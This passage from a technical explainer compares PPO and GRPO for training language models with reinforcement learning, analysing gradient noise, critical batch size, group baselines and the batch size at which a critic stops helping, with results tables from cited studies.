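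They tested the method on WebShop and Sokoban, using automatic rewards. Each figure is an average reward, and the two tasks use different scales:

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
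| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The gains are small on WebShop and substantial on Sokoban, but λ may not be their main cause. Li and colleagues argue that a turn-level critic is easier to train, because a token-level critic has to handle two very different kinds of step, adding one token within a message and adding a whole block of new text between messages. Their method also clips whole turns instead of single tokens. This made clipping far more frequent, and they credit the more frequent clipping with steadier training.

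## How does rollout batch size change the noise in the gradient?

A larger rollout batch makes the gradient less noisy, as lowering λ does, without the risk of adding bias. It requires more sampling, but up to a certain size, doubling the batch lets the policy learn as much from half as many updates. Past that size, each extra response contributes less.

### Squared bias plus variance divided by B

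Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate from one response, and $\hat g_B$ the average of $B$ such estimates. The error $\hat g_B - g$ consists of the bias $b = \mathbb{E}[\hat g] - g$, which is the same for every batch, and a random part $\varepsilon$. Its squared length is $\|b\|^2 + 2\,b\cdot\varepsilon + \|\varepsilon\|^2$. The middle term averages to zero because $\varepsilon$ does. If the responses are independent, averaging $B$ of them divides the variance $V$ of one estimate by $B$, so

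$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{V}{B}.$$

The earlier choice between a good and a bad second token illustrates both terms. The true gradient for the good token's logit is 0.2. At λ = 1, a single response gives an estimate of 0.25 nine times in ten and −0.25 otherwise, so the bias is zero and the variance is 0.0225. At λ = 0, with the critic that misses the good token, a single response gives 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average is 0.1, so the bias is −0.1 and the variance is 0.01.

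| Responses per update | Mean squared error, λ = 1 | Mean squared error, λ = 0 with the faulty critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 | 0.0200 |
| 4 | 0.0056 | 0.0125 |
| 64 | 0.0004 | 0.0102 |

The biased estimate is slightly better with one response, but no batch size brings its error below 0.01.

Variance means little on its own, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies it by a hundred. The noise scale removes this dependence by dividing by the squared length of the average gradient:

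$$\nu = \frac{V}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2\left(1 + \frac{\nu}{B}\right).$$

When the batch size $B$ equals the noise scale $\nu$, noise and signal contribute equally to the squared length of the batch gradient. The λ = 1 estimate in the example has a noise scale of only 0.56, but the example involves a single logit and one clear choice. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* measured noise scales from 13 to about 4,000 for GRPO in simulated control tasks.

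Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the noise scale in 2018 to estimate how large a batch is worth using. In their empirical model, the number of updates needed to reach a given performance is

$$K(B) = K_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right).$$

Multiplying the number of updates by $B$ gives the number of responses, $K_{\min}(B + B_{\text{crit}})$. At the critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of responses. Doubling the batch nearly halves the updates with almost no increase in responses when $B$ is far below $B_{\text{crit}}$, but saves few updates and nearly doubles the responses when $B$ is far above it.

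The noise scale is only a rough guide to $B_{\text{crit}}$. A more exact formula weights each direction by the curvature of the loss, which the simple noise scale ignores. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes measurements from ordinary language-model training in which the simple noise scale underestimated $B_{\text{crit}}$ by orders of magnitude and sometimes followed a different trend. The noise scale also changes during training. *OpenGNS* (2026), which covers vision, language and diffusion models but not reinforcement learning, finds that the noise scale depends mainly on the loss a model has reached and very little on the model's size. In the control tasks, the noise scale rose sharply once a policy stopped improving, because the true gradient became small.

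### Why longer responses need larger batches

Each token adds a random term to the gradient, so longer responses tend to give noisier estimates. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) corrects an earlier remark that treating each token as a separate action makes the variance grow quadratically with length. It still gives quadratic growth as the worst case, since all $H(H-1)/2$ pairs of $H$ tokens could have positive covariance.

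For a final reward between 0 and 1, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* proves a tighter bound. Write $X_t$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. Without a baseline, one response contributes $R\,(X_1 + \dots + X_H)$. Over the policy's possible choices in a given context, $X_t$ averages to zero, which is also why baselines are safe. For an earlier token $j$, the vector $X_j$ is already fixed when the policy chooses token $t$, so the product $X_j \cdot X_t$ averages to zero as well. Only the squared terms remain:

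$$V \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[R^2\,\Big\|\sum_t X_t\Big\|^2\right] \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\|X_t\|^2 \;\le\; C H,$$

where $C$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of $X_t$. Jang's covariances are between the products $R X_t$, and individually they need not vanish. But their total cannot push the variance above $CH$, so growth is at most linear.

The noise scale also grows at most linearly with response length, provided the true gradient does not shrink as responses get longer. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the measured variance was about 2% of $CH$ for episodes of 5, 25 and 200 actions, so it grew roughly in proportion to length. GRPO's noise scale in the same task rose from 144 at 5 actions to 1,949 at 25 and 4,032 at 200.

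Ordinary RLHF can break the proof's assumption about rewards. If scores lie between −M and M, the bound becomes $CM^2H$, which is still linear in $H$. But the total KL penalty can grow with response length, and when the return can grow in proportion to $H$, the bound grows as $H^3$. The proof also does not cover GRPO's group baseline, GAE with λ below 1, or averaging over tokens when responses differ in length.

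### Comparing batch sizes at equal numbers of responses

After 100 updates, a run with $B$ = 512 has trained on 51,200 responses and a run with $B$ = 2,048 has trained on 204,800. Any advantage of the second policy may simply come from having four times as much data. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, for example, gave every mathematics run 800 updates. GRPO's average test accuracy was 40.3% at $B$ = 4 and 48.1% at $B$ = 4,096, but the second run used 1,024 times as many responses. Comparing two methods at the same $B$ avoids this problem, but comparing batch sizes avoids it only if the runs use the same number of responses.

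Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, made the comparison at equal numbers of responses. (This is a team at Tencent, not the group behind Turn-PPO.) They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems, using a checker and eight responses per prompt, and varied the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 4,096. They scaled the learning rate η with the square root of the batch size:

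$$\eta(B) = \eta_0\sqrt{B/B_0}.$$

The square root follows roughly from how their optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise dominates, doubling the batch reduces that size by a factor of √2, so the useful part of each step grows by a factor of √2 at the same learning rate. Raising the learning rate by a further factor of √2 doubles the useful progress per update, which compensates for having half as many updates.

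With this scaling, accuracy on AIME problems followed nearly the same curve for 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch when plotted against the number of responses. Batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts deviated from it. The table shows what each run needed to reach a target of about 77%:

| Prompts per batch | B | Updates | Responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
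| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |
| 256, original learning rate | 2,048 | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

The response counts are identical partly because the runs learned similarly and partly because the evaluations were widely spaced. The run with 2,048 prompts was already at 79.6% at the first evaluation where it met the target, so it may have needed fewer responses than the table lists.

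In the last row, doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate took 67% more responses. By the rough argument, the number of updates should fall to 0.71 of its former value in this case, and Li and colleagues measured between 0.75 and 0.83.

Larger batches also saved time on the same hardware, for a reason unrelated to gradient noise. The hardware reads the model's weights from memory to generate a token, and one read can serve all the responses in progress. In the PPO experiments, collecting four times as many responses took only 1.74 times as long. The time spent on the training computation grew almost in proportion to the batch size. A larger batch therefore shortens training only if the gain in speed exceeds the increase in the number of responses needed.

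### What the gradient norms imply

Li and colleagues also recorded the norm (length) of each batch gradient. By the formula for $\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B\|^2$, the norm should fall as $1/\sqrt{B}$ while noise dominates, then level off once $B$ passes the noise scale. Each doubling should therefore multiply the norm by 0.71 in the noise-dominated range. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, the GRPO norm fell as $B^{-0.468}$, close to the pure-noise exponent of −0.5. The last doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, multiplied it by 0.82, a smaller drop than the 0.71 expected from pure noise.

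Li and colleagues do not convert these figures into a noise scale, but solving the formula for ν gives very roughly 30,000 to 40,000 responses in both cases. If $B_{\text{crit}}$ is about that size, the model of McCandlish and colleagues predicts that training with $B$ = 16,384 takes 40 to 50% more responses than training with $B$ = 1,024. The figure in the table is 60%, which is reasonably close for such a crude calculation.

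PPO gave similar results for $B$ from 256 to 2,048, where the learning curves matched, but the curve at 4,096 deviated. Li and colleagues trained an internal model with 3 billion active parameters, and a critic of the same size, on 13,405 problems in mathematics, science and logic, with one response per prompt. They first trained the critic alone for 30 steps, and always set its learning rate to ten times the policy's.

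The policy's gradient norm fell as $B^{-0.471}$ over the matching range, but the final doubling, to $B$ = 4,096, reduced it by only 9.5%. The first result implies a noise scale of about 14,000 and the second about 1,200, so averaging out the noise does not fully explain the change at 4,096. Each run measured gradients on its own policy, and the learning rate at $B$ = 4,096 was 2.8 times its value at 512. Li and colleagues acknowledge that retuning only the learning rate may be part of the problem.

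Unlike the policy's gradient norm, the critic's stayed nearly flat as the batch grew, and it fluctuated more. The flat norm may mean that the critic's average gradient already outweighs its sampling noise at $B$ = 256, in which case larger batches would help it little. But the critics also differed between runs, and Li and colleagues leave the question open. For a fixed number of responses, a larger batch gives the critic fewer updates, which may matter if the policy's values are changing quickly.

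### When PPO reuses a batch

Every run in these experiments took one optimiser step per batch and used each response once. With minibatches, the noise in each step depends on the minibatch size instead of $B$, and a second pass over the batch adds no new independent responses.

Rollout batch size also affects how far clipping lets the policy move, which Jacob Hilton and colleagues analysed in 2022. Standard PPO uses the probabilities from the policy that sampled the batch both to correct for changes in the current policy since sampling and to set the reference point from which clipping limits further changes. Each new batch resets both. Suppose a run makes one pass over each batch with minibatches of 64. Over 4,096 responses it takes 64 optimiser steps, but the reference point for clipping moves eight times if $B$ = 512 and once if $B$ = 4,096. The larger rollout batch therefore allows less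 total movement, even though each step's gradient is just as noisy.

Hilton and colleagues separated the two functions by measuring clipping from a moving average of recent policies. Training depended much less on batch size when they combined this change with square-root scaling of the learning rate and a single pass over the data. Li and colleagues tested the simpler case without the moving average, so their batch-size range of 256 to 2,048 does not apply directly to PPO with several steps per batch.

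### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

A fixed $B$ can cover many prompts once or fewer prompts several times. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* separates the variance into $\Sigma_w$, the variation between responses to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$, the variation between the average gradients of different prompts. With $m$ responses per prompt, averaging within a prompt leaves $\Sigma_w/m + \Sigma_b$. Averaging over the $B/m$ independent prompts then gives

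$$\text{Cov}(\hat g_B) = \frac{\Sigma_w}{B} + \frac{m\,\Sigma_b}{B}.$$

For a fixed baseline, $m = 1$ is therefore always at least as good as any other choice. The paper tested $m = 1$ against $m = 8$ at equal $B$ with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and automatic rewards. The baseline in both cases was each prompt's success rate, measured beforehand. An approximate measure of variance, taken from the optimiser's running averages, was higher for $m = 8$ at all 20 steps. The gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics.

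Li and colleagues found no such difference when they compared eight responses per prompt with 16, keeping $B$ at 1,024 or 2,048. The two settings gave similar learning curves and gradient norms at each value of $B$, so the researchers concluded that only the total number of responses mattered.

The main difference between the tests is the baseline. Li and colleagues used GRPO, where more responses per prompt also give a more accurate group average. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that if the average excludes the response being scored, its variance is $p(1-p)/(m-1)$, where $p$ is the success rate and $m$ is the number of responses per prompt. At $p = 0.5$, going from eight to 16 responses reduces the standard error of the average from 0.19 to 0.13, but halves the number of prompts in a batch of fixed size.

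The two effects can roughly cancel. With a group baseline, the noise within prompts grows by a factor of about $m/(m-1)$. Writing $w$ and $b$ for the total variances in $\Sigma_w$ and $\Sigma_b$, the noise is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{m}{m-1}\,w + m\,b, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad m \approx 1 + \sqrt{w/b}.$$

Doubling $m$ from 8 to 16 leaves this sum unchanged if $b$ is about 1% of $w$. A small $b/w$ is plausible for mathematics alone, where the gradients of different problems have much in common, but less plausible for a mixture of domains.

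The tests also counted responses differently. Li and colleagues discarded groups whose responses were all right or all wrong, and counted only the rest. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing both outcomes, and a group of 16 has an 81% chance. Larger groups therefore waste less sampling on hard prompts, but counting only the retained responses misses this benefit. Their sampler also favoured prompts with success rates near 50%, for which groups are rarely discarded anyway.

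Other results do not give a single best group size. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which used automatic rewards, a fixed sampling budget and five runs per setting, the best size was mostly 64 and rose to 128 for larger budgets. By the rough formula above, 64 would be best only if $b$ were about 1/4,000 of $w$, so the limited supply of prompts or the avoidance of uniform groups may also have mattered. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the best size varies between datasets and during training, and proposes periodically estimating it from a small pilot sample.

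Cost can favour repetition as well. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives the best number of responses per prompt as approximately

$$K^\star = \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prefill}}}{c_{\text{decode}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}}\right\},$$

where $c_{\text{prefill}}$ is the cost of processing a prompt, $c_{\text{decode}}$ the cost of generating a response, and the σ² terms are the variances within and between prompts. If a prompt costs a tenth as much as a response and the variance within prompts is 100 times the variance between them, the formula gives about three. Long prompts with short responses justify more repetition. The formula concerns estimates of the training objective and leaves out any improvement in a group baseline.

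### Reading a baseline from the policy's hidden states

The conflict between prompt diversity and an accurate baseline disappears if the baseline doesn't need many responses per prompt. A critic can supply such a baseline, but *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* proposes POISE, a method that takes much less compute. As the policy processes text, each layer produces hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. POISE averages the hidden states from one middle layer over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, adds three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens, and fits a linear regression on these features to predict the prompt's expected reward. It samples two responses per prompt and uses the features of each to compute the baseline for the other.

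The paper compared this probe with a separate critic on 20 combinations of model and dataset. The probe's average error was smaller in 16 of them. For Qwen3-4B on one mathematics set, the error was 0.141 for the probe and 0.262 for the critic. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the critic received only the prompt and had to learn from 4,096 examples, while the probe also received a complete response.

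When Qwen3-4B was trained on six domains with automatic rewards, POISE averaged 58.1%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averaged 56.8% with eight responses per prompt. A third method used two responses per prompt, with each one's reward as the baseline for the other, and averaged 56.4%. That baseline is very noisy, so the gap of only 0.4 points suggests that the extra prompts made up for much of the noise, although DAPO also differed in other ways.

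On mathematics alone, POISE scored 50.1% and PPO with a full critic scored 49.3%. A version that broke the independence rule by computing each response's baseline from that same response scored 40.7%. The probe gives one value per prompt, so, unlike a critic used with GAE, it cannot distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a response.

### Normalising advantages with few responses

GRPO computes the standard deviation used to rescale advantages from one prompt's responses, so its estimate is less reliable than PPO's, which normally uses the whole batch. For roughly bell-shaped scores, the typical error in the estimate is about 27% with eight responses and about 2% with 1,024. Counting tokens instead of responses overstates the sample size, because tokens from the same response share a reward.

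Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, argue for using the whole batch even without a critic. One of their objections to GRPO is that the advantages explode when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, because the standard deviation approaches zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the advantages stay bounded in this case, though trivial differences in reward receive full weight. The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G - 1$, where $G$ is the group size. Apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation, the squared advantages in a group then sum to $G - 1$ unless all the rewards are equal.

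Suppose a reward model gives seven responses a score of 2.00 and the eighth 2.01. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others each get −0.35, the same as if a checker had marked one response right and seven wrong. With a 0-or-1 checker, a group of eight with both right and wrong responses always has a standard deviation between 0.35 and 0.53, which limits the distortion. The standard deviation of a learned reward model's scores has no such lower limit, so the problem is more serious in ordinary RLHF.

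Group normalisation also changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for 0-or-1 rewards, the group's standard deviation measures the learning signal from that prompt. With the sample standard deviation as the divisor, averaging over random groups gives the following sizes for the push towards success:

| Success rate | No division, 8 responses | Division, 8 responses | Division, very large group |
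|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.219 | 0.434 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.079 | 0.196 | 0.300 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.099 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives hard prompts more relative weight, but much of this effect disappears in small groups. A single correct answer among eight responses gets an advantage of 2.47, whereas dividing by the true standard deviation at a 1% success rate would give about 9.9. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves more generally that, in groups with mixed results, correct answers get too little credit on very hard prompts and too much on very easy ones.

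Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this reweighting because every response in the batch gets the same factor, as *SeeUPO* (2026) points out. Hu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's estimator is biased, but their test for bias is too strict. It requires the normalised advantage to equal the original one on average, so dividing by any known constant other than 1 would also fail. More usefully, their proof shows that a response's own reward affects its divisor, an effect that fades as the sample grows.

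Whole-batch normalisation generally did better in their experiments. On mathematics with a code tool and a checker, subtracting the group average and then dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave 24.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The method also used a different KL penalty from GRPO's, so normalisation may not account for the whole gain. In another test, they trained on only 30 AIME problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the following year's, while whole-batch normalisation reached 71% and 2.5%. GRPO's score of zero on the new problems suggests that its training run had broken down more generally.

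Hu and colleagues also ran one test in which they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on 20,000 varied prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. With one response per prompt and whole-batch normalisation, the model scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, compared with 46.8 for GRPO with four responses per prompt. The single-response policy also stayed closer to the reference model. For open-ended prompts, a group baseline may therefore add little if the batch is already varied.

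## At what batch size does a critic stop helping?

The batch size at which a critic stops helping depends on the task. A critic usually makes the gradient less noisy, which matters most when each update uses few responses. A bootstrapped critic can also bias the gradient, and adding responses does not remove that bias. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* trained policies with and without a critic at many batch sizes. On mathematics, PPO with its best setting outperformed training without a critic at up to 256 responses per update, but not at 1,024. On much longer terminal tasks, it was still ahead at 512.

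### How close a batch gradient comes to the true direction

The squared error of a gradient includes errors in length as well as direction. For example, including a response's own reward in GRPO's group average shortens the average gradient but leaves its direction unchanged. Length matters little in practice because optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before taking a step, so *To Critic Or Not To Critic* compares methods by the cosine of the angle between the batch gradient and the true gradient. For a small step of fixed length, the expected improvement is proportional to the expected cosine.

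The paper approximates that expected cosine by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\right] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where the alignment $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average gradient and the true one, and ν is the noise scale. The random part of a batch gradient averages to zero, so its component along the true direction averages $c$ times the length of the average gradient, whatever the batch size. Noise makes the batch gradient longer, by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. Dividing the component by the length gives the formula. It is an approximation because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, but the error is small when batch gradients vary little in length.

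When $B$ is far below $\nu$, noise limits the cosine to about $c\sqrt{B/\nu}$. As $B$ grows far above $\nu$, the cosine levels off at $c$.

### The crossover formula

Suppose PPO has both a lower noise scale and a lower alignment than GRPO. The two expected cosines are equal when

$$c_{\text{PPO}}^2\,(B+\nu_{\text{GRPO}}) = c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\,(B+\nu_{\text{PPO}}),$$

and, with κ short for $(c_{\text{PPO}}/c_{\text{GRPO}})^2$, solving for $B$ gives the crossover batch size

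$$B^* = \frac{\kappa\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-\kappa}.$$

PPO performs better at batch sizes below $B^*$, and GRPO performs better above it. If the formula gives $B^* \le 0$, GRPO performs better at every batch size.

Take some invented numbers. A heavily bootstrapped critic gives $c = 0.6$ and ν = 200, and a group baseline gives $c = 0.95$ and ν = 2,000. Then κ is about 0.3989 and $B^*$ = (797.8 − 200)/0.6011, or just under 995. A second, lightly bootstrapped critic has $c = 0.9$ and ν = 600, also invented. It crosses the group baseline only at about 11,700. These are the expected cosines:

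| B | Heavy bootstrapping | Light bootstrapping | Group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 16,384 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

In the last row the group baseline has overtaken the lightly bootstrapped critic by about 0.01, which would probably look like a tie in a training experiment. If two methods have the same alignment, their curves approach each other but never cross. Doubling both noise scales doubles $B^*$, so if longer tasks have noisier gradients, the critic should stay useful up to larger batches.

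### The design of the experiment

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* reports more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. At each batch size, PPO and GRPO trained on the same number of rollouts with the same policy objective, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages. PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO usually 16. The critic always trained on actual rewards. PPO's λ depended on the response length and a setting, α. PPO bootstrapped heavily at α = 0.1 and lightly at 0.5 and 1.5.

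| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Task | Pendulum and HalfCheetah | Competition and school problems | Bash commands in a sandbox |
| Longest rollout | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| B | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

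Every rollout received one reward, given at the end. This reward was the rescaled total of the simulator's usual rewards in the control tasks, and it came from a checker in mathematics and from hidden tests in the terminal tasks. The paper counts a method as ahead only if its lead is more than twice the standard error of the difference.

### Results with language models

The mathematics scores are average accuracies over five test sets. The untrained model scored 20.0%.

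| B | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

The best PPO setting led GRPO by 2.7 points at B = 4 and by 1.9 points at B = 16. From B = 1,024 onwards, GRPO was clearly ahead of heavily bootstrapped PPO and level with the two PPO settings with lighter bootstrapping. Heavily bootstrapped PPO improved by only 0.9 points between B = 256 and B = 4,096, as expected of a method close to its alignment limit.

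The terminal results are average scores on two sets of tasks, and the starting model scored 18.0%:

| B | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller sizes, and all three methods finished within 0.6 points of each other at the largest. The standard errors come from repeating the evaluation, so they exclude variation between training runs. That variation seems to have mattered, because at B = 512, α = 1.5 scored 1.3 points higher than α = 0.5 on the tests but 4.3 points lower on held-out tasks from the training collection. PPO led in all four small-batch comparisons, so its overall lead there is more credible than any single margin.

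### Longer and harder tasks

The control tasks vary only the rollout length. "GRPO from 256" means GRPO was ahead at a batch size of 256 and at every larger size tested. "Level from 256" means PPO was not ahead at 256 or any larger size tested, and the methods were tied at the largest size.

| Task | Actions | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
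| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

With heavy bootstrapping on Pendulum, lengthening the episode from 5 actions to 200 moved the crossover from 4 rollouts to 65,536, the largest batch in the study. HalfCheetah, which has more joints to control and a higher noise scale, favoured the critic more at each length. The exception to the trend of later crossovers in longer episodes was heavy bootstrapping on the longest HalfCheetah task, where PPO's lead ended at a smaller batch than at 25 actions. This may be because a longer episode gives an inaccurate critic more chances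 to mislead the policy.

On the longest HalfCheetah task at B = 65,536, PPO without any bootstrapping scored almost the same as PPO with α = 1.5, so the critic was still useful purely as a baseline. A critic used only this way does not bias the gradient, and under the cosine model it should never do worse than a noisier unbiased method. As the batch grows, though, its benefit becomes too small to justify training the critic.

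### What the critic costs

Training and running a critic takes computation that GRPO avoids, but a critic can reduce the amount of sampling needed. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* estimated the GPU time each run needs for generating responses, training the policy and critic, and copying the new policy to the machines that generate text.

In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 at B = 128 took an estimated 91 H100 GPU-hours and scored 33.8%, while GRPO at B = 512 took 342 GPU-hours and scored 32.9%. These estimates exclude the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was done once for all the PPO runs. Adding all of it to this one PPO run gives 141 GPU-hours, still well under half of GRPO's total. The estimates also exclude the processors that run the sandboxes. Their use grows with the number of episodes, so including them would favour the smaller batch further.

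At B = 2,048, GRPO matched both PPO settings with 18 to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO at B = 1,024 had the highest test average and used less computation than any run at B = 4,096. Generation takes about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal tasks, so the critic is more worthwhile when collecting episodes takes a lot of GPU time.

Pretraining the critic also complicates the claim that the methods used equal numbers of responses. In mathematics, the critic first trained on 3,200 responses from the untrained model, and a full run at B = 4 uses another 3,200. The extra responses did not train the policy directly, and they are a negligible share at B = 256, but at B = 4, the smallest batch, PPO used twice as many responses as GRPO.

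### Does gradient noise explain the crossover?

The paper measured $c$ and $\nu$ directly in the control tasks. It estimated the true gradient from about two million rollouts, then applied PPO's and GRPO's formulas to the same frozen policies. The cosine model fitted well, and its predictions for smaller batches were typically off by 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum.

On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, and with heavy bootstrapping it fell further as training went on. PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic made both the noise and the alignment worse, so according to the formula, GRPO should do better at any batch size. The measurements come from one training seed per setting. They support the direction of the trade-off but do not predict the batch size at which the better method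 changes in each pair of training runs.

For language models, the explanation is an extrapolation. The only language-model gradients measured come from a single mathematics run, and they were used to check GRPO's group size. A group size of 16 gave a cosine within 0.02 of the best available at every batch size tested, so a poor choice of group size probably doesn't account for GRPO's losses. But at B = 4 the mathematics runs had to use two groups of two. A pair of responses has at most a 50% chance of containing one right and one wrong answer, so at least a quarter of those batches should have given GRPO no signal from the reward.

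The model also treats the critic as fixed, but a larger batch changes the critic's training data. Li and colleagues at Tencent note that the policy and the critic may have different critical batch sizes, but they did not measure the critic's. If larger batches make the critic more accurate, its alignment rises with $B$ and the crossover occurs at a larger batch size.

The methods may also have tied at large batches because the model had little left to gain on the mathematics tests in 800 updates. GRPO's average on those tests did not improve between B = 1,024 and B = 4,096. On held-out problems from the training collection, where scores were still rising, PPO with α = 1.5 reached 57.5% at B = 4,096 and GRPO reached 56.8%, a gap slightly more than twice its standard error. The learning rate was the same at every batch size, and a different schedule could shift the crossover.

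All the language-model critics in the main comparison had access to information hidden from the policy: reference solutions in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. In mathematics, this access made surprisingly little difference to the policy's performance. With α = 1.5, the critic explained 97% of the variance in reward at the last token with the solutions and 53% without them, but the policies' test averages were within 0.3 points of each other. The paper does not include this comparison for the terminal tasks or for heavy bootstrapping, which relies more on the critic's predictions.

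Terminal training was asynchronous, so the model kept generating episodes while its weights were updated. GRPO must wait for the slowest of 16 episodes to compute an advantage, and by then the policy may have changed. A larger batch takes longer to fill, so fewer updates happen during one episode. Some of GRPO's improvement at B = 2,048 may therefore come from fresher data rather than lower noise.

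None of the runs used a learned reward model or a KL penalty, so the crossover sizes don't carry over to ordinary RLHF. On the Pendulum control task with 25 actions, dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation made GRPO noticeably worse, which supports the earlier concern about doing this with continuous rewards. By the end of training, the spread in some groups was hundreds of times that in others.

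### Can batch size explain why earlier comparisons disagree?

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite verdicts on simulated control. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, found that PPO beat GRPO and several simpler baselines on every task except CartPole, a short balancing problem. They used eight parallel simulations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, varied the number of simulations from 1 to 128 and found that their method without a critic did best on all four of their tasks at 128. These are some of their scores after 200 rounds of training:

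| Parallel simulations | HalfCheetah, PPO | HalfCheetah, no critic | LunarLander, PPO | LunarLander, no critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,346 | 1,032 | 118 | 74 |
| 16 | 736 | 1,000 | 158 | 76 |
| 32 | 1,142 | 1,941 | 158 | 170 |
| 128 | 1,517 | 2,774 | 201 | 257 |

This looks like the same crossover, at a size that differs between the tasks. Eight simulations would fall on or near the side where PPO does better. With only four training seeds, the scores are noisy, as PPO's drop between 4 and 16 simulations on HalfCheetah shows.

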